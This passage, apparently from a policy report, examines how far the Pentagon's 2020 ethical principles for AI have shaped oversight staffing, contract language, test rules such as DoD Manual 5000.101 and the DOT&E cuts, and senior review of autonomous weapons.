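GAO cannot compel the Pentagon to act, so in its October 2026 review it suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out the earlier recommendations on collaboration and the workforce. It also recommended that the Secretary give the working council a charter and address the staffing needs of the Responsible AI Division. The Pentagon agreed to both new recommendations by email. NPR reported that it had implemented neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the review was published. A more serious concern is that the Pentagon accepted the staffing recommendation although CDAO officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to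 hire anyone. The recommendation doesn't require the Pentagon to fill the seven vacant posts, so it may try to satisfy GAO without filling them.

### How far to trust the answers

The figures on the ten systems come from a survey, so they depend on what officials knew and were willing to tell an auditor. Officials have a reason to make their office look good, and "we have taken steps" is a safe answer because almost anything counts as a step. Their unflattering answers are more believable, since an official has little to gain by telling Congress's auditors that none of a system's requirements match the tenets. The complaints about missing tools and secretive vendors are a little less reliable than those answers, because an office might exaggerate its difficulties to get more money or excuse a delay.

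GAO has a more demanding method, a framework for auditing AI that it published in 2021 with key practices, questions and procedures for auditors. It applied the framework to a Department of Homeland Security AI system that detects personal information in cybersecurity data, checking each of 11 practices. According to OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*, the department had fully implemented four practices and partly implemented five. It had not documented where the development data came from or assessed whether the data were reliable, which were the other two practices.

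The "traceable" principle should prevent this sort of failure. The Homeland Security audit also relied partly on what officials said, but the auditors asked about specific practices, which are harder to answer with a general assurance. A survey question about oversight bodies would not have revealed the gaps in the data records. If GAO audited even three or four of the Pentagon's ten systems in this way, we would probably learn more about military practice than from a survey of all 378.

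The survey answers reported here do not establish whether any component rejected, delayed or restricted a system because of the principles. The survey closed five months before the Pentagon adopted its January 2026 strategy, which put speed first, so the answers may describe a more careful period than the one that followed.

### Why both sides can cite the review

Critics who regard the principles as window-dressing can cite several of these findings. The Pentagon published a plan, the Pathway, and authorised ten people to run it, but left most of the jobs empty. Its council stopped meeting, and four of ten systems had no matching requirements after four years. Signalling theory treats costly commitments as more credible. Writing the Pathway cost the Pentagon little, and it mostly didn't pay the salaries, which would have been a continuing expense.

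Those who see a real but slow commitment can point to the 35 finished lines of effort, the oversight bodies in nine components and the audit itself. The Pentagon had to answer for its unfinished work, as Kamminga had expected. Without a published plan, GAO would have had no list of 64 promises to check. However, the Pentagon doesn't seem to have suffered much so far for falling short. A critical report, answered by email, is a much milder punishment than the voters' anger in Fearon's model.

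Officials in four components regretted the loss of the council, which is the best evidence against the view that all of this was for show. They had problems they wanted to solve and expected colleagues elsewhere in the Pentagon to be able to help. GAO's review suggests something close to the reverse of the usual decoupling, at least in these four components: staff were trying to put the policy into practice, but the Pentagon's leaders did not give them the people, tools or binding rules to do it.

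## Have the principles reached US contracts?

A contract could give the principles some of the force they lack inside the Pentagon, because a company has to meet the contract's terms even if Pentagon staff see the principles as advice. Since 2020 the Pentagon has tried a solicitation, a pilot, a set of worksheets and a checklist, but it apparently hasn't written a standard clause that contracting officers must use.

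### The first solicitation

When Shanahan talked about "non-obligatory language in contracts" in February 2020, he meant it as the start of a conversation with industry. Nextgov reported that he wanted to ask companies whether they could address each of the five principles "at some point along the way" through research, development and testing. Officials also said a steering group would work on procurement guidance, but would not say who was in it.

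JAIC went a bit further in a March 2020 solicitation, asking bidders how their products had addressed the principles. The solicitation was for the Joint Warfighting National Mission Initiative, a programme to support combat operations with AI. According to JAIC, the principles appeared in the performance work statement, the part of a solicitation that describes what the contractor has to do.

In May 2020 JAIC and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, awarded the consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year task order worth $800 million, MeriTalk reported. Nand Mulchandani, JAIC's chief technology officer, said this was one of the Pentagon's first attempts to put its ethics policies into a solicitation. He also described a "huge internal debate" about how to turn the principles into code.

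The citation created only a small duty. Bidders had to describe their approach in writing, but they didn't have to supply evidence of it. If the government then made the winner's answer part of the contract, the company would have to do what it had described, but a company could simply describe its usual practice in flattering terms. JAIC had not yet worked out how to judge the answers, so a contracting officer would have struggled to show that one fell short, and a losing bidder would have had little basis for a protest. MeriTalk's report doesn't cover what Booz Allen wrote or whether its answer affected the award.

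### A pilot with no published results

Congress soon asked about the same problem. Section 235 of the defence authorisation act for 2021 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to assess whether the Pentagon had the ability, resources and expertise to ensure that the AI it acquired was ethically and responsibly developed, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*. The Secretary then had to brief Congress, but the section did not set a rule about what contracts must contain.

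In July 2021, two months after the Hicks memo, JAIC announced in *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to Pilot a Responsible AI Procurement Process* that it would pilot a review to ensure that any AI it acquired was in line with the principles. JAIC planned to develop the procedures through Tradewind, its marketplace for buying AI. Its partner was the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that was also working with the World Economic Forum on a certificate for responsible AI. A certificate might have been useful because a buyer can easily require one in a contract and check whether the company has it. The institute also hoped to create procurement models that other countries could adopt.

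JAIC and the institute don't seem to have published any results. There is no public count of the purchases they reviewed and no public example of a bid that JAIC rejected or changed. This may be partly because CDAO replaced JAIC less than a year after the announcement. Tradewind continued under CDAO, and GAO found that by 2023 some of its materials advised buyers to consider intellectual property and data rights when negotiating AI contracts. The pilot may have contributed to that advice, but advice is a much weaker result than the review JAIC had announced.

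After the Hicks memo, the law firm Perkins Coie told companies to expect agencies to include the principles in contract requirements and use them when evaluating bids. Five years later, the public evidence that agencies have done so is still limited to a few scattered cases.

### What the worksheets changed

The Defense Innovation Unit went further than JAIC in applying the principles to real projects. In November 2021 the unit published guidelines as worksheets, with questions about planning, developing and deploying an AI system. Companies, Pentagon customers and the unit's own programme managers all had to answer them. Eleven companies building prototypes for the unit tried the guidelines in 2022.

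The Defense Innovation Unit's 2022 review doesn't name these projects, but it describes a dispute in one of them. A company was reluctant to explain how it checked for unintended bias because it feared revealing commercially sensitive information about its algorithm. The unit promised to keep the answers confidential and to ask permission before sharing them, unless the law required disclosure. It also explained that it didn't need the source code, only a description of the metrics the company used during training and deployment. This resolved all of the company's concerns.

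So the guidelines changed what the government knew about the product. Without the worksheet, the company might never have explained its bias checks to anyone in the Pentagon. The documents clearly link this effect to the "equitable" principle. However, the review doesn't report that the company improved its checks or that the unit changed or rejected the product after reading the answer. Because the company was promised confidentiality, another Pentagon office considering the same software would need its permission to see the answer.

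Some companies were unsure whether the guidelines were law and asked their lawyers. The Defense Innovation Unit says that they are programme recommendations, but that a contract may oblige a company to comply, usually by completing a worksheet that the unit accepts. That makes the guidelines stronger than the language Shanahan had in mind. Still, the unit says that a company can complete the process successfully without resolving the problems it finds, as long as it has raised and documented them.

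This is a sensible rule for prototypes, because companies that expect a penalty for admitting a weakness will hide it. It works less well once the army wants to field the product, because somebody then has to decide which documented problems are acceptable, and a completed worksheet doesn't settle that.

The burden on companies was small. The unit estimated that each worksheet would take 2 to 6 hours, or roughly 6 to 18 hours for a project that went through all three stages, though risky projects could take much longer. Several companies at first gave answers too short to judge. The work was harder for the government, because each project needed a programme manager, a technical expert and support from a dedicated Responsible AI team. The unit had these people, but most Pentagon offices would have to borrow them, and CDAO had few to lend.

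The unit also noticed that companies that understood Responsible AI well tended to perform better overall, and recommended that solicitations give bidders credit for it. The review gives no figures for this correlation, and a sample of 11 companies can't be very strong evidence. Well-run companies are probably good at both. But if the correlation holds, even a programme manager who doesn't care about ethics has a reason to ask the questions.

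The guidelines had the least effect after deployment. Pentagon customers rarely budgeted for monitoring models in use, so they often depended on companies to monitor themselves. Most companies that reached this stage were slow or reluctant to share how they ran and updated their models unless the government specifically required it. This is a good argument for contract clauses, particularly because it comes from an office that preferred collaboration.

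### The toolkit's questions

CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, released in 2023, covers most of what the army in the drone example would want in its contract. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* has a section with questions for buyers and developers. One is whether the acquisition requirements follow the principles on issues such as documentation, usage rights and "access for model auditing". Another, on liability, is whether the supplier and the buyer have agreed "who is responsible and who is accountable, depending on the scenario" if a purchased system goes wrong in use.

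The toolkit also includes the question "Have you and the vendor budgeted for RAI activities?" and lists eleven examples, including updating model cards, continuous monitoring, routine audits and procedures for retiring the system. This is a direct response to the kind of problem the Defense Innovation Unit had found with monitoring. Other questions cover where the training data came from, who collected and labelled them, and how they were modified.

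The toolkit's questions are good, and a competent contracting officer could turn many of them into clauses, but they come without suggested wording. The toolkit is also voluntary, so a team can answer "no" to every question and still sign the contract, or not use it at all without having to explain why.

### What buyers have to work with

In June 2023, GAO reported that many parts of the Pentagon were already buying, developing or using AI, but that there was no department-wide guidance on how to acquire it. The military services had no guidance of their own either, although their officials said it would help. GAO also interviewed 13 private companies about how they buy AI, and some stressed the importance of negotiating data rights.

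The Pentagon agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations and planned to publish an instruction on buying AI by September 2024. GAO's website lists the four as open, but its progress notes seem to date from the winter of 2023–24, so they don't show whether the instruction appeared. More recent evidence suggests that it did not, at least for a long time. In November 2025, two Purdue University researchers compiled a list of the documents that govern Pentagon software purchases, and it includes no such instruction. In April 2026, Courtney wrote in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the gaps GAO had found persisted across the services.

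Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, considers the Air Force's AI acquisition guidebook the most structured process in any of the services. The Air Force wrote it with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it takes a programme manager from defining the problem to specifying what the company must deliver. Courtney says that programme offices use it inconsistently because it is an informal guidebook and not a binding instruction.

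GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 purchases at four agencies, including four at the Pentagon, and analyses 44 related contracts and agreements. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from buying AI, and GAO warned that they were missing chances to reuse good contract terms on data rights or testing. If an Army lawyer spends months negotiating a clause that gives auditors access to a company's training records, the next office to buy AI may have to draft its own from scratch. The Pentagon had already recommended sharing lessons learned, as one of eleven examples in the toolkit's budget question, but GAO found it wasn't collecting them systematically. The Pentagon agreed to change its policy.

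Even a firm rule about contracts would not cover every purchase. The Pentagon can buy research, prototypes and some follow-on production through "other transaction" agreements, which are generally exempt from the federal procurement regulation, so officials have to decide which protections to include. GAO found that agencies sometimes use these agreements to develop more advanced AI. It also found cases in which companies had introduced AI to an agency that had no specific requirement for it, so officials had no requirement to which they could add a principle.

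The regulation is also getting shorter. In April 2025 the President ordered officials to rewrite it to include only provisions that statutes require or that serve certain other purposes, such as simplicity and national security. A record-keeping clause for AI might qualify on security grounds, but its supporters would have to argue for it while other officials are looking for text to delete.

### A test on an imaginary programme

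Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, assessed the Pentagon's guidance by inventing a programme and checking what guidance its staff would have. Comparing many real programmes over several years could show whether the guidance is good enough, but the documents are hard to get.

Lugo and Davis imagined a system that combines images, radar and signals intelligence, and recommends targets to a human operator. It has to run close to the fighting, often without a good connection. They took it through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software, and rated the guidance on five subjects. Guidance was "explicit" if it contained a direct mandate, an assigned role, a trigger for a decision or a specific content requirement. It was "partial" if it was relevant but too general to apply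 consistently, and "absent" if there was nothing useful. As a control, they did the same for an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

| Subject | Rating for the targeting system | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific criteria are in supplementary guidance, which an office may overlook |
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum content on the origin, labelling quality and versions of training data |
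| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and software |
| Updates and maintenance | Partial | Triggers for retraining and limits on declining performance are incomplete |
| Human oversight | Partial | No standard criteria or review points in the buying process |

The guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner, which suggests the gaps come from AI and not just from loose Pentagon rules. The gap in traceability could be the most harmful. If the targeting system picked the wrong building, staff might not be able to tell whether the cause was a hacked program, poisoned training data or a compromised model. The "traceable" principle has called for auditable data sources and design documents since 2020, but a programme office can still finish its planning without deciding how to link those sources and documents to the software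 soldiers use.

The human oversight rating is the most relevant to the Pathway. Lugo and Davis found that the available guidance, including the Pathway, contained useful advice on accountability and intended uses. But nothing in the buying process requires an office to stop and show that it has followed this guidance.

These ratings warrant caution because the author with defence acquisition experience made all of them alone, and another expert might draw the line between "partial" and "explicit" elsewhere. Testing got the higher rating only because Lugo and Davis counted the supplementary guidance. They also studied documents, not behaviour. A good programme office might write a much better plan than the guidance requires, and a hurried one might ignore even an explicit rule.

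### Clauses for a different set of principles

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It set two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for the large language models (the models behind chatbots) that federal agencies buy. The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies.

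In December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) set out how agencies must apply the order in procurement. Every new solicitation for a language model had to include contractual requirements on the principles. Where practicable, agencies were also to add these requirements to existing contracts before using an option to extend them. Agencies had to update their procurement policies by 11 March 2026.

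The Pentagon issued its guidance on 20 October 2026, in a memo from John Tenaglia, who heads its office for contracting policy. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the memo came with three templates. The first is a form where the office that wants the model selects what the company must disclose. The other two provide standard language for the solicitation and the contract. Tenaglia noted that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory, but let the components adapt the wording to each purchase.

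This missed OMB's deadline by seven months, unless the Pentagon had already updated its policies less visibly. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instruction in May, so it was late too. But the President's order led to template contract language in only 15 months, while the 2020 principles still don't seem to have any.

| | Ethical principles (2020) | Unbiased AI Principles (2025) |
|---|---|---|
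| Issued by | Secretary of Defense | President, with instructions from OMB |
| Scope | All of the Pentagon's AI | Language models that agencies buy, except in national security systems |
| Duty to put them in contracts | No general duty | Yes, in every new solicitation |
| What the company must provide | Depends on the buyer | Use policy, model or similar card, user resources, feedback channel |
| If the company doesn't comply | Depends on the contract | The agency can end the contract if the company refuses to correct a breach |

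The 2020 principles were probably not too vague for a contract, although JAIC's trouble with evaluation criteria suggests otherwise. "Truth-seeking" is hardly more precise than "traceable", and EPIC (2026) and three other civil-society groups criticised the Unbiased AI requirements as ill-defined in their August 2026 comments on GSA's draft contract terms for civilian agencies. Vought got around this by having agencies ask for specific documents, which a contracting officer can check without having to define truth. The Pentagon could have done the same for traceability by requiring a datasheet and a model card, since both formats already existed.

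The newer principles also came with a penalty. Vought told agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", to make it easier to end a contract if the company refuses to fix a problem. McCarter & English's *Flag On The Field*, a lawyer's guide for contractors, warns that companies could face claims for breach of contract and possibly under the False Claims Act, which punishes knowingly false claims for government money. The guide also lists the five principles of 2020 among the policies that Pentagon suppliers should know about, but doesn't mention any penalty for ignoring them.

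Who did the work probably also mattered. JAIC and later CDAO were AI offices, which could publish toolkits and persuade people to use them. Tenaglia's office sets contracting policy, and he wrote directly to the services' acquisition leaders. OMB had also set a deadline from outside the Pentagon. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy likewise assigned the acquisition under secretary to put an "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts within 180 days.

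The Pentagon's templates are still weaker than a prescribed clause. One example of a prescribed clause is GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft for civilian purchases with an instruction that the contracting officer "must insert" it in solicitations and contracts for AI.

### Why the comparison is not quite fair

The Unbiased AI Principles were about buying from the start. The 2020 principles also cover how the Pentagon develops, tests and uses AI, so they could have an effect outside contracts too.

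The newer principles also require less of suppliers. Companies that make language models usually write acceptable use policies and model cards anyway, so a supplier may be able to comply with documents it has already published. Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Suppliers would face much higher costs if they had to open their training records to military auditors, and the Pentagon might have to pay more or lose some bidders. Still, the minimum documents help somewhat with traceability. The 2020 principles had not secured model cards for offices that buy chatbots, but an order against "woke AI" may now do so.

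The effect of political backing is harder to separate from the other factors. The President who backed the Unbiased AI Principles was still in office when the templates came out, and officials knew he cared about the subject, so perhaps any form of instruction would have worked. The comparison shows that the Pentagon can write contract language for loosely worded AI principles, but not whether it did so because of the order, the deadline, the penalty or the President's interest. The templates are less than two months old, and there is no public evidence yet that they have changed what a company delivers.

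Most importantly, the requirements don't apply to national security systems, a legal category that includes equipment integral to a weapon and systems for commanding forces. OMB only encourages agencies to follow the memo for these systems as far as practicable, and Vought referred agencies to existing policies, including Directive 3000.09 and the Pathway. The memo probably wouldn't cover the drone software, both because it is part of a military system and because a program that labels vehicles in video isn't a language model.

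## Have the principles changed how US military AI is tested?

The Pentagon's test rules cover the drone software that the new contract templates probably miss. Since December 2024, a binding manual has required military testers to evaluate AI systems against all five of the 2020 principles. This is one of the principles' most concrete results in the United States. But less than six months after the manual took effect, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth cut the office that wrote it from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30.

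### From test images to a snowy forest

Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specifications while engineers are still building it. In later operational testing, soldiers use the system in realistic conditions. The military services' own agencies run these trials. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, oversees the trials of programmes on its list and reports directly to the Secretary and to Congress. Monitoring continues once the system is in use.

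CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) divides AI testing into four parts: the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the system with its users, and the whole combination on a representative mission. Good results in one part don't guarantee good results in the next. The drone software might find vehicles reliably on the company's workstation but do worse after engineers compress it to fit the drone's small computer. CNAS (2025) similarly warns that technical measures of performance may not match performance in operations.

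Suppose the army requires the software to find 90% of vehicles. The company trains it on desert video shot in summer and sets some of the images aside for testing. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Test set | Vehicles shown | Vehicles found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert in summer (the company's test) | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Forest in snow | 200 | 100 | 50% |
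| Mixed: 900 in desert, 100 in snow | 1,000 | 905 | 90.5% |

The company reported its 95% honestly, and with 1,000 vehicles the margin of error is only about 1.4 percentage points. But that margin applies only to other images of the same kind. The software may have learned to look for sharp shadows on pale ground, which don't help it find vehicles under snowy trees. The mixed test could mislead a buyer most, because the software passes it but finds only 50% of the vehicles in snow, which is the rate a brigade in northern Europe would get.

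Testers of ordinary hardware can usually predict how it will perform in conditions they haven't tested. If a gun works at −20°C and at 40°C, it will probably work at 10°C, and the next gun off the production line will behave in much the same way. Both predictions are less reliable for learned software. Its logic comes from patterns in the training data, and training it twice on the same data can produce two different models.

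The army can't test every combination of conditions either. Five kinds of terrain, four seasons, four kinds of weather, three altitudes and three cameras make 720 combinations, and testing each with 200 images would take 144,000 images. CDAO's leaflet *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) acknowledges that testing all operating conditions is impossible. If the company retrains the model to recognise vehicles in snow, the army can't assume that the model still finds 95% of vehicles in the desert.

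### What the manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, requires operational testers to collect the data they need to judge whether an AI system is effective and suitable. An evaluation of the five principles must inform that judgement. Each programme's test strategy must also "document and demonstrate alignment" with the principles in the context of the mission.

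On their own, these two duties would be easy to satisfy with a few paragraphs of reassuring text. The manual sets no minimum score for any principle, and it refers testers to the voluntary Responsible AI Toolkit for specifics. The manual's more useful provisions are elsewhere, and most of them don't mention the principles.

The most important rule for "reliable" is to test the system on data that its developers never see. This data must share no examples with the training data and must include unfamiliar conditions as well as familiar ones. An army test agency that followed this rule would be fairly likely to discover the problem with snow before a brigade did. The agency would still have to decide for itself what counts as an unacceptable result.

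The manual turns the "traceable" principle into a requirement for records. The test strategy must include a model card and a data card (much the same as a datasheet). The programme manager must also ensure that testers can get the training data, the trained models and the rights to use them. A manager who has signed a contract without those rights will have trouble complying, so the manual puts indirect pressure on managers to negotiate for them, which no procurement rule yet does. It also tells testers to work with programme managers on contract terms, including access to training data and methods.

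The "governable" principle applies to users and software. Testers must evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. They must also support monitoring after fielding, for example with automatic alerts or a way to restore an earlier version, and make it possible to detect when incoming data begin to differ from the training data. The programme manager must set criteria in advance for when a fielded system needs new tests. These requirements address the neglect of monitoring that the Defense Innovation Unit had reported.

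The "equitable" principle had less effect on testing. Bias appears in a list of things that tests of the model "may include", so a tester can leave it out.

As issued, the manual has a very large gap because it doesn't apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). DOT&E considered its test procedures for these methods immature and promised an update once the procedures mature. This was understandable in 2024, but in December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give about three million personnel access to commercial generative models. Its January 2026 strategy includes a project to develop AI agents for managing battles. Software that drafts a plan of attack may therefore not be subject to the strict rules that apply to the vehicle detector.

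### Binding rules and advice

The manual is part of a set of rules under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of all kinds of systems. Live-fire testing normally means attacking equipment to see how well it survives. For AI, the manual extends this to attacks such as poisoning the training data or using deceptive inputs to make the model produce a wrong answer.

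The AI-specific guidance for earlier stages is only advisory. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testers, describes checking "adherence to responsible AI policies" as one way to avoid costly rework. The Department of Defense (2025) followed it in September with a guidebook on autonomous systems, which recommends testing continuously and deliberately trying to make a system fail. Both came out after the change of administration, so the new leadership did not stop all work on test methods. CDAO (2024) also published its four frameworks as guidance, and some were still available on its website in July 2026.

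| Document | Date | Stage of testing | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Instruction 5000.98 | December 2024 | Operational and live-fire | Yes |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | December 2024 | Operational and live-fire, for AI | Yes, but DOT&E can approve exceptions for programmes it oversees |
| Responsible AI Toolkit | 2023 | All stages | No |
| CDAO frameworks | May 2024 | All four parts of AI testing | No |
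| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems | February 2025 | Developmental | No |
| Guidebook on autonomous systems | September 2025 | Developmental | No |

This is roughly the wrong order for the drone software. The company can still collect video of snow cheaply during development. By the time operational testers apply the binding rules, the army may have paid for most of the work and promised the tool to a brigade.

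### Were the principles the reason?

The manual cites both Esper's 2020 memo and Hicks's 2021 memo, so its paragraphs on the principles clearly came from them. Testers had already been working towards something like this. In slides from October 2023, DOT&E listed new ways of measuring the "ethical, responsible and accountable" aspects of Pentagon guidance among its research priorities. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) describes testing and Responsible AI as two halves of one CDAO programme. Jane Pinelis, who led that programme, described its aim as systems that meet requirements and "support missions through ethical action". CDAO also paid for software tools to test models. Kitware, one of the contractors, presents them on its *CDAO JATIC* page partly as a way to put the principles into practice.

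Most of the manual probably has causes other than the principles. In the introduction to its January 2025 annual report, DOT&E justified its new test policy by citing the pace of technological and geopolitical change. The 2023 slides also mention a practical fear that the services would field AI before anyone knew how to test it properly. Withholding test data from developers is ordinary practice in machine learning, so testers would very likely have required it without Esper's memo. The principles may have mattered more for the records, because they gave testers an official reason to ask companies for material that the companies would rather not share.

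It is harder to tell whether testers have since evaluated a real system against the principles. DOT&E's annual reports would be the natural place to look, but the Pentagon had removed all the unclassified ones from DOT&E's website by 31 July 2026, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

### Fewer testers

Testers were short of resources for AI even before the cuts. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reported that they lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against technologies such as AI, and that the new manuals were supposed to help.

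Hegseth signed the order to shrink DOT&E on 27 May 2025, leaving it with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and a senior leader. Figures for its earlier size differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defence official who put the staff at 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. The number of civilian posts had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

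The office also lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The directorate had sponsored research on testing AI, including a project described in Freeman and Kerr's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024). For AI, losing it may matter more than the total number of posts lost, because somebody still has to write the missing procedures for generative models.

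The money followed later. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a budget document, gives these figures for DOT&E in millions of dollars:

| Budget line | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 136.2 | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live-fire testing | 109.6 | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| Test activities and analyses | 102.9 | 76.5 | 0 |
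| Total | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |

The two-thirds cut is only a request, which Congress can change. Congress kept the budget almost intact for 2026, even though most of the staff were gone. The Senate's draft defence bill would give DOT&E more work on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Duplication or independence?

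In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* reports that he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The argument has some force because the services' own agencies run the tests, while DOT&E's staff largely review other people's plans and results. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

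In the same budget request, the Department of War asked for $3.8 billion for the science and technology of testing, up from $1.7 billion in 2026, and $1.2 billion for central investment in test facilities, up from $0.8 billion. These increases suggest that the department is still interested in testing, although it wants to shrink the independent check on the services.

Critics want to keep that check. Former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*) that the cut could speed up fielding but risked losing independent oversight. A service that has spent years on a programme has an interest in a good test result, and outside review is redundant only if the service's own testing was honest and competent. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that faulty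 weapons will eventually cost far more than the cut saves.

Even at $250,000 a post, abolishing 96 posts would save only $24 million a year, so most of the claimed $300 million saving would have to come from contractors and test activities. In their August 2026 letter, Warren and other members of the two armed services committees complained that the Pentagon had supplied no analysis to justify the decision, and asked who had calculated the saving. Congress had also ordered a report on how the reorganisation affected testing. The Pentagon had not delivered it by May 2026, well after it was due.

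The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The staff cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing or been cancelled, and it is unclear how many of the programmes involve AI. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they didn't know well, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching soldiers with undocumented shortfalls. Staff have a reason to say this after cuts to their office, but GAO itself concluded that the staff losses limit the depth and breadth of oversight. Military Times points out that GAO found a risk but did not identify a faulty system that oversight had missed.

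The test manual still applies to programmes that have left the list. But DOT&E no longer reviews their test plans, so a service can largely decide for itself whether a paragraph on the five principles is good enough.

### A board that can waive the rules

The Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 that set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" the board is supposed to eliminate. Hegseth said in a speech that the Pentagon now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

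The manual is department policy, so the board could presumably waive its rules on model cards, withheld test data or the principles for a particular programme. It could not waive the operational and live-fire tests that federal law requires for major programmes. The existence of this power is not evidence that anyone has used it on an AI test, and using it sparingly might even help, for example by removing paperwork that nobody reads. But a programme manager who knows a waiver is available has less reason to plan for the full tests.

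The strategy also calls for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release, which leaves very little time for an independent trial. In 2022, CDAO argued in its slides on testing that the Pentagon "does not need to be fastest" and should aim to develop AI fast enough and better. The 2026 strategy uses the phrase "speed wins", which GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* links partly to China's military build-up.

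Hegseth summed up the case for speed in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers who wait three years for a perfect tool are in danger while they wait. Drone software that finds half the vehicles in snow may well be better than none, as long as the crew knows it misses the other half. But the crew can know this only if somebody has tested the software in snow, so an army that wants to field imperfect AI early has a particularly strong reason to keep its testers.

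### The test methods ordered in June 2026

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House's 5 June memorandum on AI in national security, could fill some of the gaps. It gave the Pentagon (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. It also called for a roadmap that includes an AI test range.

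The memorandum is more demanding than the 2020 principles on one point. In the principles, "reliable" covers testing within a system's defined uses. NSPM-11 also calls for AI to be "robust", which it defines to include performance outside the intended operating conditions. Test methods based on that definition would have to cover the snowy forest even if the company had sold its software for deserts. The memorandum's definitions don't include traceability.

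The deadline was 3 October 2026, and it is unclear whether the agencies met it. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's summary, notes that the methods go to the White House for review and are published only "where appropriate". The agencies could therefore already be using a finished set that neither the public nor a company preparing a bid can read.

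## Have the principles decided which systems are fielded?

Testers can find that a system works badly, but other officials decide whether soldiers get it. Since 2012, the Pentagon has required senior officials to review weapons that can choose their own targets. Since 2023, those officials have also had to check the weapon's AI against the five principles. This is the clearest case of the principles being a condition for fielding, but there is no public example of a weapon that the review stopped or changed. The review doesn't cover Maven, the targeting software that American forces used in the 2026 war on Iran.

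### Which weapons need senior approval

Directive 3000.09, a binding internal policy, requires the review. Its latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets by itself, even if an operator can watch and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen, although its software may find, track and rank candidates.

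A weapon remains semi-autonomous when its operator chooses specific targets, such as one vehicle or a particular formation of tanks. An instruction to attack any tank of a certain model is too general to qualify.

Four kinds of weapon don't need senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment
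- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships, again by firing only at equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic attack

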